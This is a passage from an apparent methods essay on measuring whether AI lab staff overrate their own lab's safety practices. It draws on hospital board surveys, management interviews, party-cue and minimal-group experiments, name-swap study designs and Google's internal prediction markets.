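Applying the formula to this table gives own-lab effects of 1, 0 and 3 again. The subtraction lowers a lab's rating of itself and its rivals' ratings of it by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

But the outside scores do help explain the differences. C's reputation among its rivals, after correcting for leniency, was 4. The experts give it a 6, so its rivals underrate it by 2 points. C's staff grade 1 point more harshly than average, so if they shared the experts' opinion they would give their lab a 5. They gave it a 6, which overrates it by 1 point. C's own-lab effect of 3 therefore consists of 1 point of self-inflation and 2 points of disparagement by rivals:

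| | Staff overrate their own lab by | Rivals overrate it by | Own-lab effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lab B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lab C | 1 | −2 | 3 |

C's staff looked three times as biased as A's, but by the experts' standard both staffs overrate their labs by the same amount.

This split assumes that average leniency is zero, meaning that the three staffs together are exactly as strict as the experts. The cross-ratings show only that B's staff are a point more lenient than A's, and A's a point more lenient than C's. If every staff is really 1 point stricter than assumed, the same ratings imply that the staffs of A, B and C overrate their own labs by 2, 1 and 2 points, and that rivals overrate A and B by 1 point each and underrate C by only 1. C's effect is still 3, but it now consists of 2 points of self-inflation and 1 of disparagement.

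Having both the experts and the labs' staffs rate made-up labs can show which split is correct. Suppose the experts give one a 5. If the staffs of A, B and C give it 5, 6 and 4, the original split is correct. If they give it 4, 5 and 3, the alternative is correct.

Outside scores can also reveal an error that every staff makes about every lab. Suppose the staffs are as strict as the experts on average, but the experts give the labs 5, 4 and 4. The own-lab effects still don't change, but A's staff overrate their lab by 3 points, B's by 2 and C's by 3. B's staff showed no favoritism in the cross-ratings, yet both they and their rivals rate B much too highly. People who work in AI might share this error because they all believe the industry's usual precautions are good enough. That would be a bias toward the industry rather than toward one company, so comparing the labs with each other couldn't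 reveal it.

### What a difference score hides

Researchers usually want to know what favoritism is related to as well as how much of it there is. For example, they may ask whether employees who overrate their lab are more reluctant to report problems there. Subtracting the outside score from each employee's rating and finding that the difference is related to reluctance would not be enough to show this. People who admire their lab may be reluctant to report it whether or not it deserves their admiration, in which case the relationship would be due entirely to their high ratings and not to overrating.

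Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018), in *Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test of Self-Enhancement*, illustrate the problem with four imaginary people:

| | Ray | Sam | Tom | Kate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated ability | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Tested ability | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Difference | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Happiness | 20 | 12 | 12 | 10 |

In this constructed example, each person's happiness is exactly twice their self-rating, so tested ability has no influence on it. Happiness still has a correlation of .38 with the difference score, which a researcher might wrongly take as evidence that overestimating oneself makes people happy. Sam overestimates himself far more than Tom does, but they are equally happy because they rate themselves the same.

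The alternative keeps the two measurements separate in a regression, an equation that estimates how much each one matters when the other stays the same:

*outcome = b₀ + b₁ × self-rating + b₂ × outside score*

Overrating is related to the outcome only if b₁ is above zero and b₂ is below zero. When two people have the same ability, the one with the higher self-rating overrates himself more, so he should be happier. The same goes for the less able of two people who rate themselves equally. For the four people above, b₁ is 2 and b₂ is 0, which fails the second requirement. Equivalently, |b₁ − b₂| − |b₁ + b₂| must be significantly above zero and b₁ must be larger than b₂.

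The choice of method affects conclusions about real data. *Enhanced versus simply positive* (2018), which introduced the method, suggests that many effects earlier researchers attributed to self-enhancement came from a positive view of oneself alone. Krueger, Heck and Asendorpf argued that comparing b₁ with b₂ has the same flaw as a difference score. Humberg and colleagues agree, but reply that their method also requires b₂ to be negative, so it finds no effect of overrating if, for example, b₁ is 5 and b₂ is 3. They later defended the method against Klaus Fiedler in *The true role that suppressor effects play in condition-based regression analysis*.

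The method would be hard to use on AI labs for a different reason. Everyone at a lab has the same outside score, so a survey of five labs has only five outside scores, however many employees answer, which is far too few to estimate b₂ reliably. Using separate scores for safety frameworks, testing and openness would help only somewhat, because a lab that does well on one often does well on the others. The method would work much better in a study of several hundred hospitals.

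Even a simple list of difference scores can mislead. Suppose the staffs of five labs all rate their own lab 8, and the outside scores are 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The differences are then 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Ranking the staffs from least to most biased by these differences just reverses the order of the outside scores, because every staff gave the same rating. Any mistake in the outside scores also carries over into the ranking.

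Krueger and colleagues proposed a less ambitious measure, which counts people as wrong only if they think they are above average but are below it. This discards a lot of information but doesn't require a common scale. A survey of American hospitals used much the same comparison.

### Hospital boards that thought they were above average

Jha and Epstein (2010), in *Hospital governance and the quality of care*, surveyed the chairs of hospital boards. They started from the 2007 scores of 3,410 nonprofit hospitals on how well they treated heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, according to HealthLeaders Media's *Half of Nonprofit Hospital Boards Don't Value Clinical Quality as Top Concern* (2009). They then drew a random sample of 1,000 hospitals, with extra ones from the top and bottom tenths. The chairs answered between November 2007 and January 2008, as O'Reilly (2009), in *Quality of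 care low on hospital boards' priority list*, reported, so their answers and the scores date from about the same time. In all, 722 chairs responded. (HealthLeaders Media counts them out of 1,000, and Fierce Healthcare's *Study* out of 922.)

One question asked chairs to compare their hospital's performance on national quality measures with that of the typical American hospital. *Blindfolds on?* (2015), a blog post, quotes the results. Chairs at 66% of hospitals rated theirs better or much better, and only 1% rated it worse or much worse. Among the low-performing hospitals, 58% of chairs said better or much better, and none said worse.

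A hospital's poor performance therefore made surprisingly little difference to what its chair believed. If the chairs had known their scores, nearly all of those at low-performing hospitals should have said "worse". Private knowledge can't explain their answers, because the question was about specific measures. A chair might well know that her nurses were unusually kind, but their kindness wouldn't raise the hospital's score for treating pneumonia.

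Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for the chairs' mistakes, but it doesn't explain why nearly all of them were flattering. Jha said in The Upshot's *Quality in the board room—not just the operating room—can save lives* (2015) that most board members are community leaders who serve to support fundraising. According to HealthLeaders Media, 93% of hospitals had financial performance on the agenda of every board meeting, but only 63% had quality. Still, more than two-thirds of chairs said they were somewhat or very familiar with the measures. Ignorance alone should also produce mistakes in both directions, because a chair who doesn't know how her hospital compares could guess "worse" as easily as "better", or guess "about the same". The chairs seem to have assumed, when they didn't know, that their hospitals compared well.

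In a later survey of English hospitals, to which 132 of 171 board chairs responded, Jha and his colleagues found that English chairs had more expertise in quality than American ones and spent more of their time on it, but still greatly overestimated how well their hospitals performed. This makes it harder to blame such overestimates on ignorance alone. If the same is true of AI, putting safety experts in charge of a lab wouldn't guarantee an accurate view of how it compares with others.

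A survey in the Australian state of Victoria is less convincing. Almost all of the 233 board members who responded thought their health service's care was at least as good as that of the typical service in the state. This could be true if most services are about equally good, so it is not the "mathematical impossibility" that Duckett calls it in *What information should a hospital board receive about hospital quality?* The American survey avoids this problem by separating "better" from "about the same" and comparing the answers with each hospital's score.

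The Victorian researchers blamed such results on a lack of reliable information about other hospitals, or a failure to use it. *Blindfolds on?* argues that organizations also fail to measure themselves properly. It describes Israeli fighter pilots who reported in good faith that their missions had gone very well, until the air force put recording devices in the planes and found that they had performed considerably worse. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests asking a lab's employees whether they have seen any measurements of what they are rating.

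These surveys show that people can greatly overrate their own institution, but the respondents were board chairs, not ordinary employees. The surveys also didn't ask them to rate named competitors, so we can't tell whether they would have been just as generous to a competing hospital.

### Managers who couldn't grade their own firms

The World Management Survey is closer to lab staff's situation because it questions people who run part of an organization day to day. *Management Practice & Productivity* (Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues, 2007) reports on interviews with plant managers at more than 4,000 medium-sized manufacturers in Europe, the United States and Asia. The interviewers asked about 18 topics, such as how the firm ran its shop floor and promoted its workers, and scored each from 1 to 5 against written descriptions of poor, average and good practice. The managers didn't know how the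 scoring worked, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firms were doing.

At the end of each interview, the interviewers asked managers to rate their firm's management as a whole from 1 to 5, leaving out their own performance to avoid false modesty. These ratings were only weakly related to the interviewers' scores and to the firm's business results. This was true in every region and in both well-run and badly run firms. The interviewers' scores were associated with higher productivity, faster growth and better returns.

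When insiders and outsiders disagree, either group could be wrong, and the business results help to decide which. If the managers had known things about their firms that the interviewers missed, their ratings should have predicted results at least as well as the interviewers' scores did, but they didn't. A similar check on AI labs would compare both groups' ratings with later events, such as security breaches, although five labs may have too few of these to give a clear answer.

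The interviewers' scores were also based on what the managers had told them, so most of a manager's relevant private knowledge went into both ratings. He could describe how his plant tracked its targets or dealt with poor performers, and a trained listener could tell from the description whether the plant was well managed, but he couldn't judge that accurately himself. Bloom and colleagues think this is because most firms never compare their practices with accepted ones or with those of other firms. PEDL (2017), a later review of research on management, likewise says that managers seem not to know how well their own firm is run, or what good management is, or both.

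That finding is evidence of ignorance rather than favoritism. If every manager had rated his firm exactly 1 point too high, the correlation with the interviewers' scores would still have been 1. If the managers had guessed at random, the correlation would have been zero even if their average was right. To detect inflation, we need to know how high the ratings were.

Binfire's *Beauty of Three Simple Management Practices*, a blog post that appears to reproduce the researchers' own account of a larger sample, reports that 79% of more than 8,000 organizations in 20 countries called their management above average. The post contrasts this with the researchers' finding that only 15% of American companies, and fewer than 5% elsewhere, scored above 4 out of 5. That comparison exaggerates the error, because the average American firm scored 3.25 in the 2007 study, so a firm could be well above average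 without reaching 4. It is fairer to compare the 79% with the roughly half of firms that would be above average. The gap still suggests considerable inflation, though it is unclear what people meant by "average".

Some of the disagreement may also come from what the survey measured. Scur, Sadun and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *World Management Survey at 18* that the survey leaves out innovation, finance, pricing and marketing. A manager might give his firm a 5 because it invents excellent products, while the interviewer gives it a 2 because it keeps poor records. One overall question is also less precise than an average of 18 scores, which weakens any correlation between them.

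A study of AI labs could copy the design. Interviewers would ask employees open questions about what happens at their lab, such as "What happened the last time a test result threatened a launch date?", and score the answers against written descriptions of good and bad practice. Open questions keep people from giving the answer they think the interviewer wants. The interviewers would ask for an overall rating only after these questions. In the management survey, a supervisor also listens to many of the calls and scores them separately, which shows whether two outsiders give the same answers similar scores.

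The interviews would be affordable. Scur and colleagues put the cost at $300 to $500 each, so 40 at each of five labs would cost $60,000 to $100,000. Their interviewers usually persuade 40 to 50 percent of the managers they approach to take part. But confidentiality rules may prevent lab employees from describing a security failure, whereas a plant manager can describe how he sets targets without getting into trouble. If employees can't mention failures, the interviewers will score the lab too highly, and the staff's own high ratings will look accurate.

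### When the staff simply know more

One objection to comparing insiders' ratings with an outside score is that insiders are better informed. The hospital survey avoids this problem by asking about specific measures, and the management survey avoids it by having managers supply the facts. For labs, a researcher can compare ratings of public documents with ratings of things that only staff can see.

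Suppose a lab's staff rate its published safety framework 7 and outside experts rate it 6, after correcting for different standards. Both groups can read the whole document, so private knowledge shouldn't explain much of the 1-point gap. On security, the staff rate the lab 8 and the experts rate it 5. If favoritism adds 1 point to each staff rating, the other 2 points of the security gap come from what the staff know.

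However, favoritism may differ between the two questions. Staff can flatter their lab more freely when nobody can contradict them, so favoritism could account for all 3 points of the gap on security. It could account for more than 3 if staff also know about failures that should have lowered their rating. The gap on public questions is therefore the more reliable estimate of favoritism, but it applies only to those questions. Kenny found that people who overrate themselves on one trait often don't on another, which is a reason not to extend the estimate to security.

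Comparing employees within a lab gives some idea of who is right about the hidden questions. The security team knows much more about security than the sales staff. If the sales staff rate the lab's security 8 and the security team rates it 5, the better-informed employees agree with the outsiders, and private knowledge can't justify the sales staff's rating. If the security team rates it 8 and the sales staff rate it 6, private knowledge looks like a better explanation. But the security team would also be grading its own work. The managers' instruction to leave out their personal performance was meant to prevent modesty, and a similar instruction might reduce boasting here.

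The best way to guard against the objection is to use questions with definite answers. SaferAI's criteria could supply them, because many are about whether a company's framework contains a particular commitment. A researcher could give employees a list of ten commitments and ask which ones appear in each lab's framework. Suppose every framework contains five of them. The staff of one lab say their own framework contains two commitments that it lacks, and they overlook none, a net error of 2 in its favor. For a typical rival, they wrongly include one and overlook two, a net error of 1 against it. Knowing their own lab better should lead staff to make fewer mistakes about it, but it wouldn't explain why those mistakes mostly favor the lab.

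Even these mistakes can be innocent, since an employee may remember a precaution her lab takes and assume it is in the published framework. Letting people consult the documents while they answer would largely prevent this, and any remaining flattering mistakes would be hard to attribute to a lack of information.

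## Experiments that hide or swap the name of the organization

Researchers can also give everyone the same text and change only the name on it. Suppose a random half of a lab's staff grade a page of safety policy under their own lab's name, and the other half grade it under a rival's. Random assignment divides well-informed employees and admirers of the lab about evenly between the halves, so private knowledge and selection can't explain a difference in grades. Any difference too large to be chance is the effect of the name, or the label effect. This effect may not be favoritism, because a name can give graders true information.

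### Favoritism between groups that barely exist

In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) tested whether merely sorting people into groups is enough to make them favor their own. They grouped teenagers aged 14 and 15 on trivial grounds in order to remove the influence of earlier contact, conflict and practical interests, according to FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*, a chapter in an open teaching resource. The teenagers still favored their own group when they handed out real rewards and penalties.

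*Ingroup bias as a function of salience, relevance, and status* (Mullen, Brown and Smith, 1992) combined 137 tests of in-group bias and found a moderate effect overall, which was stronger in real groups than in artificial ones. Higher-status groups showed more bias when the groups were artificial, but slightly less when they were real. High-status groups favored themselves more on the qualities most relevant to the comparison, and low-status groups did so on less relevant ones. An experiment on labs should therefore use passages on several topics, because a single topic could make one lab's staff look more biased than another's.

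An experiment that names only one rival might find more favoritism than one that names four. *The minimal group paradigm*, a study that created three artificial groups instead of two, found no discrimination between them, perhaps because people are more likely to think in terms of "us" and "them" when there are only two groups. That study was preliminary, though, and real groups often discriminate against several others.

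In experiments that divide money, it is easy to define what no favoritism would look like. Houf and Schwieren (2026), in *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy*, had 376 people at two German universities put coins into cups for members of their own group and for outsiders. In each round, a participant silently chose one of two cups and rolled a die. A roll of 1, 2 or 3 meant that the coin should go into the chosen cup, and any other roll meant the other cup. Nobody could see the choice or the roll, so cheating was easy. But whichever cup people choose, an honest player puts half the coins in each on average, or 15 out of 30. The measure of favoritism was

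*(actual coins − expected coins) / expected coins*

Participants who had only these two cups throughout gave their own group about 15.6 coins in the first 30 rounds, 3.8% more than the expected 15, and about 16.2 in the next 30, 7.8% more than expected. Other participants later got a third cup for a middle group of people at their university who liked the same painter but had attended another session. An honest player would put 10 coins in each cup. These participants gave their own group about 11.8, the middle group 9.7 and the outsiders 8.5. When the middle group shared only their university or only their preferred painter, participants treated it like the outsiders.

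However, people may give a colleague an extra coin simply because they think they should help their own group, without holding a false belief about her. In *"Do the Right Thing" for Whom?*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues asked 502 Americans to split 100 points between a member of their own group and a member of another. On average, the other group's member got 12.5 points less than an equal share. When the researchers told participants to do what they thought was morally right, the shortfall dropped to 7.2 points, although some participants favored their own group more than before.

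Grading safety policies is different because one policy may deserve a higher grade than another, so equal grades are not a sensible benchmark. A better benchmark is the grade the same page receives when the names are swapped, because as a piece of writing it deserves the same grade under either name.

### One peace plan, two authors

*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports two studies that varied the stated source of a peace plan. In the first, Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli plan less favorably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians rather than to the Israeli government. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side.

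Members of a group may distrust its leaders. When Maoz and colleagues attributed a proposal to Israel's government, which was dovish at the time, Jewish hawks, but not Jewish doves, considered it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. Lab employees who distrust their managers might likewise rate a policy lower when it carries their own lab's name. The average effect of the label could therefore be zero because loyal employees raise the grade and disillusioned ones lower it.

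People can also react to what an opponent thinks of a proposal. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews' ratings of an Israeli concession depended on whether a news report said the other side had accepted or rejected it. Passages for lab staff should therefore leave out praise or criticism from competitors.

Comparing ratings under only two names can't show whether their own government's name raised Israelis' ratings of the plan or the Palestinians' name lowered them. To find out, a researcher also needs ratings of the plan with no name on it.

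### Welfare policies under either party's name

Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, included such a condition in a series of experiments on American politics. The first experiment had no unnamed version. It involved 79 college students with strong political views, 48 of them liberal and 31 conservative. Cohen told them that he was studying memory and gave them an invented newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. One version of the proposal paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, with full medical insurance and a guaranteed job when benefits ended. The other paid $250 a month and stopped after a year and a half. The report claimed that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of Republicans supported the proposal, or the reverse. Students then rated their own support from 1 to 7:

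| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Generous policy, Democrats in favor | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Strict policy, Democrats in favor | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous policy, Republicans in favor | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Strict policy, Republicans in favor | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals rated a harsh policy backed by Democrats almost 2 points higher than a generous one backed by Republicans. Conservatives preferred the generous, Republican-backed policy by more than 3 points. Each party was also more persuasive when it took an unexpected position. Similarly, a strict safety policy might impress people more under the name of a lab they consider careless, which would partly hide favoritism toward their own lab.

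Cohen's second experiment used 54 liberals and left the parties out of some of the reports. When the parties weren't mentioned, the liberals preferred the generous policy, rating it 4.75 and the strict one 3.31. Democratic support raised the strict policy's rating by about 1.7 points, to 5.00, and Republican support lowered the generous policy's rating by about 1.6, to 3.20. But each report that mentioned the parties said one was in favor and the other against, so these changes could come from loyalty to one party or dislike of the other. An experiment on labs can avoid this problem by putting only one lab's name on each passage.

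Careless reading doesn't seem to explain the results. In a third experiment, conservatives saw both policies side by side. Those who learned the parties' positions remembered about as many details as those who didn't (9.8 on average, compared with 10.1), but they preferred the generous policy while the others preferred the strict one.

The students didn't think party positions had influenced them much. In the first experiment, they rated what a typical Democrat or Republican believes at 3.25 out of 7 as an influence, and the proposal's details at 5.71. In the second, students who had seen the parties' positions did not report significantly more influence from them than students who hadn't. Asking lab employees whether their employer's name affects their judgment would therefore be a poor substitute for an experiment.

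### When the label matters less

*Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* (Tappin and Hewitt, 2021) reports that perhaps hundreds of survey experiments have found that party positions influence opinions. But the size of the effect varies a great deal. The online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate* (2011) describes two experiments in which 2,473 and 3,713 American adults read a news article about expanding or cutting Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Changing the policy from an expansion to a cut moved their attitudes by 21% to 28% of the scale, while reversing the parties' positions moved them by only 9% to 11%.

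The same appendix calculates that in Cohen's experiments, the policy's content moved attitudes by 15% to 21%, and the parties' positions moved them by 25% to 43%. One likely reason these results differ from the Medicaid study's is that the Medicaid article devoted ten paragraphs to the policy, compared with one or two in Cohen's reports. Cohen also chose students with unusually strong political views, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra information weakened the label's effect.

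*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) tested this explanation directly in two large experiments. Information about a policy reduced the influence of party positions, but thinking harder did not by itself. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* found that party positions are less likely to move people on issues they consider important.

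Many lab employees know a lot about safety policy and care about it, so a lab's name may influence them less than party positions influenced Cohen's students. An experiment should use passages several paragraphs long, because one-sentence promises would probably exaggerate the name's effect.

### A version for AI labs

Suppose a researcher takes six passages from Lab A's safety framework and six from Lab B's, matched by topic and length so that neither name looks out of place on any of them. Staff from several labs grade all 12 from 0 to 10. Each person sees four passages under A's name, four under B's and four with no name. The researcher rotates the names between people, so that every passage appears equally often under its true name, the other lab's name and no name. The label effect is then a difference between two averages:

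*label effect of name l on staff g = average grade by g with name l − average grade by g with no name*

The results for the staffs of A and C might look like this:

| | No name | Lab A's name | Lab B's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of A | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Staff of C | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

For A's staff, the label effect is +1.0 for A's name and −0.5 for B's, so they grade the same passages 1.5 points higher under their own lab's name than under B's. Two-thirds of that difference comes from raising their own lab's grades and one-third from lowering B's, a split that a cross-rating survey couldn't have shown. C's staff grade unlabeled passages a point more harshly, but this doesn't distort the label effects, because each one compares grades from the same staff.

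C's staff also add 0.4 points for A's name, perhaps because A has a good reputation with both staffs. Subtracting those 0.4 points leaves 0.6 points that only A's own staff add. However, C's staff aren't neutral, because they compete with both labs, so it would be better to have outside experts grade the passages as well.

The experiment would need a fair number of participants. With 40 employees from each lab, each average in the table comes from 160 grades. If a person's grades typically vary by 2 points for reasons unrelated to the name, the 95% margin of error for one label effect is about 0.44 points, so the +1.0 for A's staff would be clear. But the margin for the difference between the two staffs' label effects is about 0.62, so a difference of 0.6 could be due to chance. With 160 people from each lab, that margin would fall to 0.31.

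Since everyone sees several names, some employees may guess the purpose and overcorrect, as the WNBA referees apparently did. The researcher could show each person only one name, but would then need more people, because differences in how harshly individuals grade would no longer cancel out.

### Staff who recognize the text

Removing a name doesn't always hide the author. Many Anthropic employees would probably recognize a paragraph of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Suppose lab A's employees add 1 point to any passage they believe A wrote, and half of them recognize A's passages without the name. The average rating of the unnamed passages is then half a point too high, and the label effect appears to be 0.5 points instead of 1. Employees who see a rival's name on a passage they recognize may also realize that the name is false and start to distrust the survey.

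After the grading, the researcher should ask people who they think wrote each passage. Cohen excluded a few students who guessed his hypothesis or suspected that the report was fake. Excluding every employee who recognizes a passage would be riskier, because it would remove the people who know the policies best. A researcher could instead use text from some of the other companies whose frameworks SaferAI scored. Hardly anyone at the five labs would recognize it, but the researcher could then not show staff their own lab's text under its true name.

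Rewriting the passages makes them harder to recognize but can weaken or strengthen the commitments in them. This can't create a label effect as long as the rewritten text is the same under every label, but the grades would apply to the rewritten policy and not to the lab's real one. To detect such changes, outside experts could grade the original and rewritten passages without names, and the researcher could drop any passage whose grade changes much.

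Employees may also prefer their own lab's passages without recognizing them, because they are used to its approach. The label effect does not measure this preference. It would appear in the grades for unnamed passages if A's staff rated A's text well above B's but outside experts rated the two about equally.

### Putting a false name on a real policy

Telling employees that a rival wrote something it didn't write is deception, so an ethics committee should review the plan first. Participants also need a debriefing that explains what was false and why. The risks are greater than in an experiment with an invented welfare report, because an engineer who believes that a competitor has adopted a weak security policy might tell colleagues or a reporter before learning the truth. Each participant should therefore get the correct names immediately after the last question. Early participants could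 then warn later ones, so it is best to finish the survey within a few days.

Some experiments avoid false attribution. *Does political party trump ideology?*, a Brigham Young University news article, describes a survey of 1,300 Americans about issues on which Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions during his campaign, so the researchers could truthfully attribute either to him.

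When two labs make nearly the same commitment, a researcher could swap their names without stating anything false by describing the commitment in words that are true of both. Half the staff would read the description under one lab's name and half under the other's. SaferAI's scores for individual criteria would help to find suitable commitments. However, this method tests only what the labs have in common, and staff may be most partial about the policies that make their lab different.

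### What a name can fairly tell a reader

A promise is more credible from a company that has kept its earlier ones. Someone who remembers that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card can reasonably grade a promise to publish test results lower under xAI's name than under the name of a lab that has published its own. Similarly, *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that people who are unsure of a peace plan's value can reasonably consider who supports it.

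The survey should therefore ask separately how good the policy in each passage would be if the company did everything it describes, and how likely the company is to do it. A lab's record is relevant only to the likelihood, so if the label changes the policy's grade, that is better evidence of favoritism than a change in the likelihood. If employees also think their own lab is unusually likely to keep its word, the researcher can compare their answers with the lab's record on earlier promises.

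Even answers to the question about the policy itself can depend on the lab's name, because the name can change what people think the words mean. In a fourth experiment, Cohen found that a party's support changed the facts people assumed about a policy as well as its moral associations. If a framework promises "regular" tests, a lab's employees may picture monthly tests under their own lab's name and yearly ones under a rival's. They may be right, if their lab does test every month. After people have graded a passage, the researcher should ask how often they think the tests would happen, and check their answers against the labs' testing schedules where the labs will share them.

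## Forecasts, money and claimed shares of credit as tests of favoritism

An employee who overrates her lab in a survey may never find out that she was wrong, but a forecast can be checked. If she says there is an 80% chance that her lab will publish certain test results by March, everyone can see in March whether it did. Over many such forecasts, a researcher can see whether she expects too much of her employer, without having to decide what deserves a rating of 8 out of 10.

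### Google employees betting on Google

The best evidence comes from prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. If a contract that pays $1 when Gmail reaches a target trades at 70 cents, traders think the chance is roughly 70%. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets that Google, Ford and an unnamed producer of basic materials ran for their own employees.

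The Google data cover April 2005 to September 2007, when 1,465 employees traded. Many questions were about the company's quarterly goals, such as how many people would use Gmail or whether a project would finish on time. Employees bet with play money, which Google converted into raffle tickets for $10,000 of prizes each quarter.

In an earlier draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) explain how they measured optimism. They scored each possible outcome from +1 for the best for the company to −1 for the worst, then calculated the error in the price of every trade:

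*error = final payoff − price*

A contract bought at 70 cents gains 30 cents if the event happens and loses 70 if it doesn't. When prices are right, gains and losses cancel out over many contracts. At Google, contracts on good outcomes tended to lose money. After adjusting for other pricing errors, contracts on the best outcome cost about 10 cents too much per dollar of payout, and those on the worst cost about 10 cents too little.

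The bias was much larger, about 24 cents, for questions about whether a project would finish on time. It was too small to distinguish from chance for questions about user numbers and product quality. For events outside the company, employees were too pessimistic about outcomes that would help Google.

The three companies are hard to compare. The third company's markets showed no overall optimism, but nearly all of them were about outside events such as commodity prices, so its employees may have been just as optimistic about their own projects. At Ford, traders always bet on good news by buying and on bad news by selling, so optimism can't be distinguished from a general preference for buying.

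At Google, people working on a project and their friends made a disproportionate share of the optimistic bets on it, though only the result for friends is statistically clear. The project members' bets were not especially profitable, so private knowledge doesn't seem to justify their optimism. New hires were also more optimistic than longer-serving employees. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest they hadn't yet learned that deadlines at Google were goals rather than predictions.

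Some employees may have bet on their own deadlines to impress managers, since Google showed the prices on its internal home page. But the day after Google's share price rose by 2%, contracts on good outcomes cost 3 to 4 cents more than usual. The effect was gone a day later. That looks more like sincere optimism from a good mood than an attempt to impress anyone.

The optimism had disappeared by the end of the period. The published version also reports this, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). At Google, successful traders bet against the optimists, and unsuccessful ones were more likely to stop trading. A market price can therefore become unbiased even if many employees remain as optimistic as before. A study of favoritism should record each person's forecast instead of relying on a price.

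Google later opened a second internal market, which about 15,000 employees had used by late 2022. Schwarz recounts in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* that the market's founder found the same optimism there. That year the founder ran a contest on language models, with questions such as whether Google would build one into Gmail by a certain date. He later regretted not asking whether Microsoft would build one into Outlook, because executives would have found the answers more useful.

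Those missing questions would also have helped measure favoritism. Google's employees may have expected too much of Google because they worked there, or because they underestimated how long any software project takes. If they were equally hopeful about Microsoft's deadlines, they weren't favoring their employer.

### Forecasting what every lab will do

A survey of AI labs could avoid this problem by asking each lab's staff to forecast the same kinds of events at every lab. Staff might predict each lab's score in the next AI Safety Index, whether it will keep a commitment by the promised date, and whether it will disclose a serious security incident within a year.

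Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Suppose Labs A and B each make ten promises for the coming year and keep six. A's staff had given each of their own lab's promises an 80% chance and each of B's a 40% chance:

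| | Lab A's promises | Lab B's promises |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by A's staff | 80% | 40% |
| Promises kept | 60% | 60% |
| Brier score | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Signed error (forecast minus result) | +20 points | −20 points |

Six of the forecasts about A score 0.04 and four score 0.64, for an average of 0.28. Six of the forecasts about B score 0.36 and four score 0.16, for the same average. A's staff are therefore equally accurate about both labs, but their signed errors show that they expected too much of their own lab and too little of its rival.

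People can also be both well informed and biased. Suppose A's staff had instead given 95% to each of the six promises that A kept and 45% to each of the four it broke. Their Brier score would be about 0.08, far better than the 0.24 of an outsider who says 60% every time. But their average forecast would be 75%, still 15 points too high. Private knowledge helps people tell which promises their lab will keep, but it doesn't explain why they would keep erring in the lab's favor. This is an advantage over ratings, where private knowledge and favoritism can produce the same high number.

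Forecasters also get the lowest expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. An employee who thinks the chance is 60% can expect a score of 0.24 if she says so, and 0.28 if she says 80% to make her lab look good. A prize for low scores would therefore encourage honesty, although a small prize won't matter much to someone with a fortune in company stock.

Ten promises are too few to measure a signed error well. If each promise had a 60% chance of being kept, the 95% margin of error for the share kept would be about 30 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 10 points would require about 90 promises from each lab, and few companies make that many with dates.

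Luck matters less when several staffs forecast the same promises. If A's staff give their lab's promises an 80% chance of being kept and, after correcting for each staff's general optimism and opinion of A, their rivals' forecasts predict 55%, the gap is 25 points however many promises A keeps. The formula for own-lab effects works on forecasts as well as ratings. Outcomes are needed only to tell whether A's staff were too optimistic or their rivals too pessimistic.

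Asking employees to predict the next Index score is useful because they don't have to share the reviewers' strict standards, only guess how the reviewers will apply them. But an employee who thinks the reviewers are unfair to her lab can correctly predict a C while believing it deserves an A, and her forecast would hide her favoritism. Employees could also copy the last score. The scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each changed by 0.07 or less between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, so anyone who had copied the old scores would have looked accurate and fair.

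If a lab hides its failures, its staff's optimism will look justified, so the survey should also count incidents that outsiders discover. Some employees may know of a breach that their lab hasn't disclosed, and they couldn't answer honestly without hinting at it. They would need a way to skip the question without explaining why.

A forecast about whether a company will keep a promise can affect whether it does. Google had failed for six quarters to meet its goal of hiring a senior executive, and employees' bets implied that it would fail again. After a Google executive joked about the bets to the whole company, management changed its plans and made the hire that quarter, which made the pessimistic bets wrong. Researchers should therefore keep forecasts secret until the deadlines have passed.

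It would also be better for an outsider to run the survey. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases in which companies shut down or limited internal markets at senior managers' request after the markets predicted trouble. The format is probably familiar to lab staff, since Schwarz reports that an Anthropic employee announced an internal prediction market at the company in 2024.

### Savings in the employer's shares

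Employees can also back their opinion of their company with their savings. Many Americans have a 401(k), a retirement account they pay into through their employer, and some plans let them buy the employer's shares. This is risky because a worker whose company fails can lose both her job and her savings. Yet employees in large plans put about a quarter of the contributions they controlled into company stock (Benartzi, 2001, *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock*).

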